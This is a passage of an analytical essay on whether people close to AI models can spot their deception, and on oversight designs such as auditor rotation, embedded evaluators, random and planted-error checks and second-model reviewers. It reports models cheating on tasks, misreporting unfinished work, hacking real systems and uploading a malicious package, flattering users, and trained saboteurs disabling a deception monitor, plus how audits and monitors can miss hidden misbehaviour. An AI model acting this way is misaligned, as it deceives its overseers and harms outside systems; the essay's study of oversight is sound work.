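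METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR says it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

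How much those weeks are worth depends on how quickly a dangerous tendency would show itself. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has one. If it would cause a visible incident within weeks 60% of the time, a clean record lowers the suspicion to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2%

If it would do so 10% of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 4.5%. A few weeks without incident are good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often, but almost no evidence that it isn't waiting for a rare opportunity.

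Public use also comes too late to help staff decide whether to release a model. Some models are never released, so customers can't find what staff miss in them. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic planned in August to withhold an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Its examples of clear misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, some of which Anthropic had reported itself, include deception in a simulated vending business, where the model sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. METR caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but had not checked the two models in the same way. The model also often explained away unfinished work, for instance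 by describing a problem as "directionally correct".

Several of these observations came from outside researchers, who had no inside experience of the model but gave it tasks that Anthropic had not. The programmer would recognise the last observation, since an agent that explains away a gap in its work is likely to send her a misleading report.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report repeats an argument the company made about earlier models. Anthropic thinks its models are poor at hiding what they do, so serious and widespread misbehaviour would have come to light by now. The lack of observed misbehaviour would be very weak evidence of good behaviour if the models were good at hiding it. The same report raises its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which Axios attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

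### Taking a model at its word

In those incidents, Claude models took part in hacking exercises that Anthropic ran to test them. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on 30 July 2026. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January.

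Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* on his blog thezvi, uses the incidents to question the claim that the company would notice if its models went badly wrong. The company had not noticed them until it carried out a large review, prompted by events at OpenAI. He accepts that people would probably know if the models misbehaved across the board.

The objection is a fair criticism of the company as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about whether individual employees notice deception. The test runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and no person took part in the exchange. The models also did not try to hide what they had done, so anyone who read the record could have found it.

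Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

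The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. To test the model's account, investigators changed the evidence it saw and reran it from various points in the record. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the proof was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

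The investigators also showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the exercise. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model admitted more about possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

This case is on the border between deception and error. The model's statements conflicted with information it had, and they led its developer to a false conclusion. But Anthropic describes the fault as biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Studies of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from what it represented.

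Few people can know these models better than the staff who investigated them, but the staff accepted the models' account at first. Anthropic says they were hurrying to disclose the incidents. The staff changed their minds because they ran experiments, much as Levine would expect, and outsiders with the same access could have done the same.

### A blind audit with three saboteurs

Anthropic's pre-release alignment audits, which are structured searches for harmful or deceptive tendencies in a model, had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Several months before the company disclosed the incidents, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had tested whether a shortened version of its usual audit could find models they had deliberately trained to do harm (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026).

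Researchers began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To make three saboteurs, they told a model to sabotage that work, recorded what it did, removed the instructions and trained new models on the results. They trained one saboteur on examples produced under instructions to do as much damage as possible, and the other two on examples produced under instructions to sabotage subtly, although some of those examples were blatant. They used two harmless models for comparison.

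An automated auditor, itself an AI agent, then produced about 2,100 test transcripts, with scores and summaries. Samuel Bowman, one of the paper's authors, does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits. He had two hours to review the material, without knowing which models were which, and classified all five correctly. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and below 50% for each harmless model.

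The automated auditor by itself exposed only the most destructive saboteur. It nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but its overall reports omitted them, and averaging over thousands of transcripts hid their scores. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, including those marked as bizarre.

In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a crashing program that checked other AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so the program could no longer detect deception, and reported that the service was "now fixed". Even someone who had never used a Claude model could have seen the problem by comparing the edits with the report.

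Bowman's experience may have helped him choose what to read and judge what was strange for a Claude model. But nobody gave a newcomer the same transcripts and two hours, so we can't tell from the experiment how much his experience mattered. Coin tosses would get all five models right one time in 32, so the clear examples of sabotage he found are stronger evidence than his score.

Bowman's knowledge of normal models may have biased him against the two harmless comparison models. Both behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, so he remained somewhat suspicious of them. Their behavior made his job harder, but it also exaggerates how much the audit needed him. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

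The most important limitation is that the saboteur models had not been trained to hide. Some wrote in their private reasoning, which the auditor could read, that they aimed to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect auditing to be much harder with a model whose bad work looks like honest mistakes, or one that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over. Bowman also missed some of the available evidence. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur completed the sentence with a plan to insert security flaws.

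He was also looking for saboteurs, which most employees don't do when they ask a model to fix a program. The audit therefore shows that an experienced person who suspects a model and has records of what it did can catch it when it doesn't hide its actions. It provides little evidence about what the same person would notice during ordinary work.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

Staff sometimes notice a change that the measurements miss. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update shortly before Allan Brooks began asking about pi. That May, it published an account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree).

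Before each launch, experts at OpenAI talk to the new model to catch problems that automated tests might miss. This time, some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small number of users who compared versions in a trial seemed to like the new one. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impression and released the update on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the launch the wrong decision.

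The testers' familiarity with earlier versions presumably let them notice that this one was different, but they were less able to say how. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some testers were concerned about the change in tone and style. The company's launch process also had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to confirm or refute their impression.

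OpenAI's account doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the rest. When they object, the chance that the update is bad is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. With these invented figures, most objections would be mistaken, but a company would still be foolish to ignore them if a short delay does much less harm than a bad launch.

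Flattery is close to deception but isn't always deceptive. A model that calls a weak business plan brilliant deceives its user if it has already judged the plan weak, or if it praises the plan to make the user believe in it. But OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward agreeable answers. Training like this can lead a model to give praise without having formed a contrary judgement.

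Flattery is probably also easier to notice than a single false claim for a user who knows the model well, because it affects the tone of many answers. The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence that experienced testers can notice when a model's tone changes, but much weaker evidence that they could tell its false statements from its true ones.

The users in the trial liked what the testers distrusted, possibly because the users judged each answer by how much it pleased them while the testers were looking for faults. That difference in task could explain the testers' success just as well as their experience does.

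### Whether insiders grow too trusting

Employees have reasons not to find deception. Finding it could delay a release that their team has worked on for months, and colleagues may not welcome the news. Nobody appears to have measured how much this affects what staff notice, but METR's review describes a case in which staff may have felt some pressure.

Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of whether it could work independently. METR reports that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher. In the final results, none of them thought it could be made to do so within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

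METR worried that the follow-up had pressured respondents, though it was very unsure how much. Anthropic may simply have cleared up a misunderstanding. Still, all five changes to their answers supported the conclusion that the risk was low, and METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. The survey covered the model's abilities rather than its honesty, but staff who doubted a model's honesty could face the same kind of follow-up.

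Other evidence suggests that insiders have not become more trusting in general. The staff who write Anthropic's risk reports grew more cautious during 2026. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. Its August risk estimate was higher.

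These reports did not become more confident, as they should have if working with AI models every day simply made people trust them. But the people who wrote the reports assess risk for a living and may not be typical of the staff. The models had also become more capable, which is a reason for caution however much anyone trusts them. And each report covered new models, which nobody had used for long.

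Unlike most users, a developer's staff hear about their colleagues' tests and about incidents, which can correct their own impressions of a model. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people learned how far to trust an AI assistant only when someone told them whether it had been right. An employee whose own sessions with a model have all gone well may likewise learn how far to trust it from news that it has broken into real systems.

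Someone who distrusts a model in general won't necessarily check a particular piece of its work. An engineer can believe that a model is too dangerous to release and still approve its fortieth command of the afternoon without reading it. Anthropic employs many people who study how models misbehave, yet it found that its staff approved commands with little caution.

To test whether its employees notice when a model deceives them, a developer could place a few harmless false reports in their normal work and record who notices. It could separate the effect of familiarity from that of access by comparing people who had used the model for a week with people who had used it for months, and giving both groups the same records. Anthropic has run a similar test with a dangerous command, but the people it tested were hired for the study.

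## Rotation, outside reviewers and other ways to arrange oversight

If Anthropic is right that its staff watch a model most closely in its first few days, a developer could try to keep staff alert by rotating them before they get used to the model. Auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar time limits, because long service can make an overseer both better informed and more lenient.

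### How long an auditor should stay

An auditor checks a company's accounts for its investors, but the company pays the auditor, who may work alongside its managers for years. The international ethics code for accountants defines a "familiarity threat" as the risk that, after a long or close relationship with a client, an accountant will become "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". The term covers closeness as well as familiarity, since an accountant may become too accepting through habit alone, while sympathy requires some attachment.

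Most rules require a change of the senior accountant who leads the audit, called the partner, but let the company keep the same audit firm. The European Union also requires companies to change firms.

| Rule | Longest stay | Time away afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| International ethics code, lead partner | 7 years | 5 years |
| United States, lead partner at a listed company | 5 years | 5 years |
| European Union, whole firm at a listed company, bank or insurer | 10 years, which countries may extend | 4 years |

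The best-known study of auditor tenure favours long service. *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (Myers, Myers and Omer, 2003) examined accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on estimates and timing rather than on cash received. Managers can raise accruals to make a bad year look better, or lower them to save some profit for later. American companies that had kept the same audit firm for longer reported fewer extreme accruals in either direction, which suggests that auditors who had worked with a company for longer placed tighter limits on its managers.

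Companies choose how long to keep their auditors, though, so the ones that never switch may just be stable companies with uneventful accounts. The study also measured how long each audit firm kept a client, and a firm can replace everyone working on the audit during that time.

Studies of individual audit partners are less favourable to long service. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, found that Australian partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. The study found no link between long tenure and unusual accruals. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used Chinese records to show that auditors required more corrections to accounts before publication in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's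 last year before a compulsory handover.

The last-year result is more interesting because the departing partner knew the client as well as ever. The difference was probably that a colleague would soon be reading the files. These results are compatible if most of the useful knowledge is in the firm and its records, while the sympathy is the partner's own. In that case, a company gets most of the benefit of rotation by replacing the partner and keeping the files.

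### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They walk the site, watch the work and talk to the staff daily. The commission has long limited inspectors to seven years at one site to protect their objectivity. When an inspector reaches the limit, their family has to move, and the site loses somebody who may remember how a particular pump behaved five years ago. The right limit is hard to judge because nobody can observe what an inspector would have missed by staying longer.

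Auditors and inspectors grow close to people and firms rather than to the ledger or reactor they examine. A plant manager can do an inspector a favour, take offence at a finding, or perhaps one day offer them a job. The programmer's AI model does none of this, so rotation would remove less closeness in her case than in an auditor's. It could still interrupt her habit of accepting reports without reading them.

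But that habit forms much faster than these rules allow for. Drivers using Pilot Assist became more distracted within a month, and Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session. Moving the programmer every five years would not prevent that. Her replacement may also have spent a year with the same model on another project, in which case the team would lose the programmer's knowledge of the work and still have a reader with the same habits.

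The comparison with auditors fits much better when the overseer works inside an AI company, among people who can do favours and take offence.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do damage while the company is still using it privately. The danger also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. This summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo says late tests could not have caught the underlying problem because it arose much earlier in development.

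In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included such evaluators among five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require this access at every frontier AI company because, he says, nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

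This kind of access is attractive for catching deception because most lies are discovered through evidence. An evaluator with an employee's access can read the company's records, question its staff and notice inconsistencies between the two. Someone who spends months there would also learn which tests the company trusts too much.

Companies have begun to try it, on varying terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR has started work with employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise as well as independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. OpenAI announced four groups of assessors in November, and the terms it agreed with two of them show how much "inside" can vary:

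| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Main limits on publication | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |

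*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and that OpenAI decides on any request to see more. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

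In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. She thinks evaluators need those conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

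### What METR says about its own dependence

METR has described from its own experience how an evaluator's relations with a company can affect the evaluator's work. Early in 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report.

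METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected its judgement calls. METR let any company withdraw silently partway through, set a fairly high bar for contesting a company's redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out such claims is often good editing, but readers can't tell how a less dependent evaluator would have chosen.

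This resembles the friends' hesitation to accuse each other, but it can happen without any friendship because METR needs the companies to give it access again. A new evaluator at METR would have the same need, so replacing individuals wouldn't remove it.

Personal ties may add to the problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

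The last objection seems the most serious. METR can disclose friendships or assign other people, and it already refuses funding from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees, although it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. But it can't give itself a legal right to stay in the building. Gyges goes much further and treats the banking comparison as an attempt to sabotage real oversight, but the evidence in the essay doesn't establish that. Amodei's later proposal for legislation would partly address the objection, depending on who appoints the evaluators and who can remove them.

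There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. The interpretability company Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

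### Whether to rotate them

The Chinese audit study gives the best reason to rotate evaluators. An evaluator who knows that a successor will read her notes in six months has a reason to record awkward findings now. Rotation also limits how long evaluators have to form friendships with the staff, and it does less harm than it would in a nuclear plant, because a new model may make what evaluators learned about the old one obsolete anyway.

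Rotation also has drawbacks. Few people can do the work, and a newcomer to a developer's training systems depends more on the company's staff at first, because she has to ask them how everything fits together. Each change of personnel also gives the company another chance to approve a more lenient reviewer, if it keeps the power to approve staff that OpenAI has over Transluce's team. Experience with a developer's models can be valuable too. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's joint work with OpenAI had already shown how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. That work also makes Apollo a past collaborator of the company it now assesses.

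Evaluators are unlikely to stay too long in a pilot of six weeks or four months, so for now the greater risk is that they leave before they understand what they are looking at. If the posts become permanent, staggered terms would preserve most of the team's knowledge. In a team of six with two-year terms, one person could leave every four months, and each newcomer would join five colleagues who already knew the company. Departing evaluators could move to another developer, as audit partners move to other clients, though the companies would worry about evaluators revealing their secrets to competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

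None of that helps much if the company still decides whether to reappoint the whole team. I would prioritize secure appointments over rotation.

### A reader who hasn't seen the conversation

Even without an inspector, an individual user can ask someone who hasn't followed the conversation to read the result. This guards against the influence of the AI system's earlier statements and of the user's own wish to have been right. Allan Brooks got a sober answer from a second chatbot once he phrased his question neutrally.

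Anthropic's investigation of its hacking incidents is better evidence, though the readers were AI models. Copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't seen the rest of the exercise were more likely to recognise a real system.

Context can also help a reader, however, as it helped the auditor in Xu and colleagues' simulated consulting project to spot omissions.

A sensible compromise is for the second reader to start with the original request, the files and the log, write down whether the work was done, and only then open the agent's explanation. The programmer's colleague could do this in a few minutes for a small change. These results come from AI readers, so we can only guess how much this order would help a human colleague.

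### Checks that don't wait for suspicion

A user who checks reports only when something seems wrong will miss every false report that seems plausible. She can avoid this by choosing reports at random after the agent has finished and checking those thoroughly, however plausible they seem.

Suppose she receives 750 reports, of which 15 are false, and checks a random tenth of them. At five minutes each, the 75 checks take a little over six hours. She has about a 79% chance of catching at least one false report, which may be enough to correct excessive trust in the agent. But she should expect to catch only one or two of the 15. Random checks help her judge how far to trust the agent, but they do little to protect her from any particular lie. She should still check every report where a mistake would be serious.

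Scheduled checks can fail once they become routine. Permission prompts appear whether or not the user is suspicious, yet most of Anthropic's testers still approved the dangerous command. The GitHub reviewers Yu and colleagues followed also approved more over time. Both cases suggest that a few demanding checks will work better than many trivial ones. It would also help to require evidence from the checker, such as the output of a test she ran herself, because a click doesn't show that she checked anything.

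### Planted errors

Most users never learn which false reports they missed. A team can partly fix this by having a colleague alter a few reports to claim work the agent didn't do, then tell the reviewer which ones she caught. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a harmless bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Planting errors also lets the team estimate how much it misses, which it can't do from a clean record alone. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%. If she also caught six false reports that weren't planted, there were probably about 6 / 0.6 = 10 of them, and she missed four. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The total could therefore be between 7 and 17, even before allowing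 for luck in how many of the unplanted reports she caught.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A colleague in a hurry will probably plant obvious ones, which will make the reviewer look better than she is. Knowing about the scheme may also make her more suspicious of everything, so she would catch more lies but raise more false alarms. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

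Researchers have tested parts of this measure with AI in Anthropic's study of planted commands, the blind audit of saboteur models, and Jones and colleagues' experiment on feedback. A test of the whole measure would have to run for several months in ordinary work and show whether reviewers who learn what they missed later catch more genuine false reports.

### Pairing a long-time user with a newcomer

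It seems natural to combine the programmer's knowledge with her new colleague's doubts by letting both read each report and checking it if either objects. The two judges invented earlier show why this may disappoint. The stranger called 48% of lies and 39% of truths lies, and the close friend 30% and 20%. If they judge independently, at least one of them objects to

1 − (0.52 × 0.70) ≈ 64% of lies

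1 − (0.61 × 0.80) ≈ 51% of truths

The pair catches far more lies than either member alone, but only because it is more suspicious. Its sensitivity (d′) is 0.32, the same as the friend's. If the two compared how doubtful they felt and weighed their doubts perfectly, their d′ would rise to √(0.23² + 0.32²), or 0.39, which is still poor.

Pairing a long-time user with a newcomer makes more sense as a way of finding evidence. The long-time user knows where this model tends to cut corners and which repository the work belongs in, so they can tell the newcomer where to look. The newcomer, who isn't yet in the habit of skipping the log, can then do the checking before either of them reads the summary. The friendship studies and the audit studies make this plausible, but none of them tested a pair of people reviewing an AI system. The newcomer will also become familiar with the model within weeks,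 so the pairing would lose this advantage.

### A second model as reviewer

Another AI model can review every log without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did. However, the reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model it reviews.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are by how far their mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree a good deal by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

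similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigned to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had done better than the smaller Qwen on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Because good models tend to resemble each other, the researchers also adjusted for accuracy. The link between similarity and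 marks became weaker but remained for all nine judges, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

This needn't involve anything like loyalty, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will mark it as right. Using a reviewer from another company therefore helps only if its mistakes are different, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were growing more alike as the models became more capable. Later in 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues reported much the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

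People can easily underestimate how much shared mistakes weaken a second review. If an agent's two reviewers each miss 30% of false reports, and their misses are independent, 9% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or nearly 20%.

Both studies used questions with right answers, and their models are now old. A reviewer of work reports has an advantage over those judges because it doesn't have to know the answer. It can search the log for the test run or run the tests itself, and the result doesn't depend on which company trained the reviewer. Similarity should matter more where the reviewer has to use judgement, such as deciding whether the tests covered what the user asked for. A team should spend its human reader's time on those decisions.
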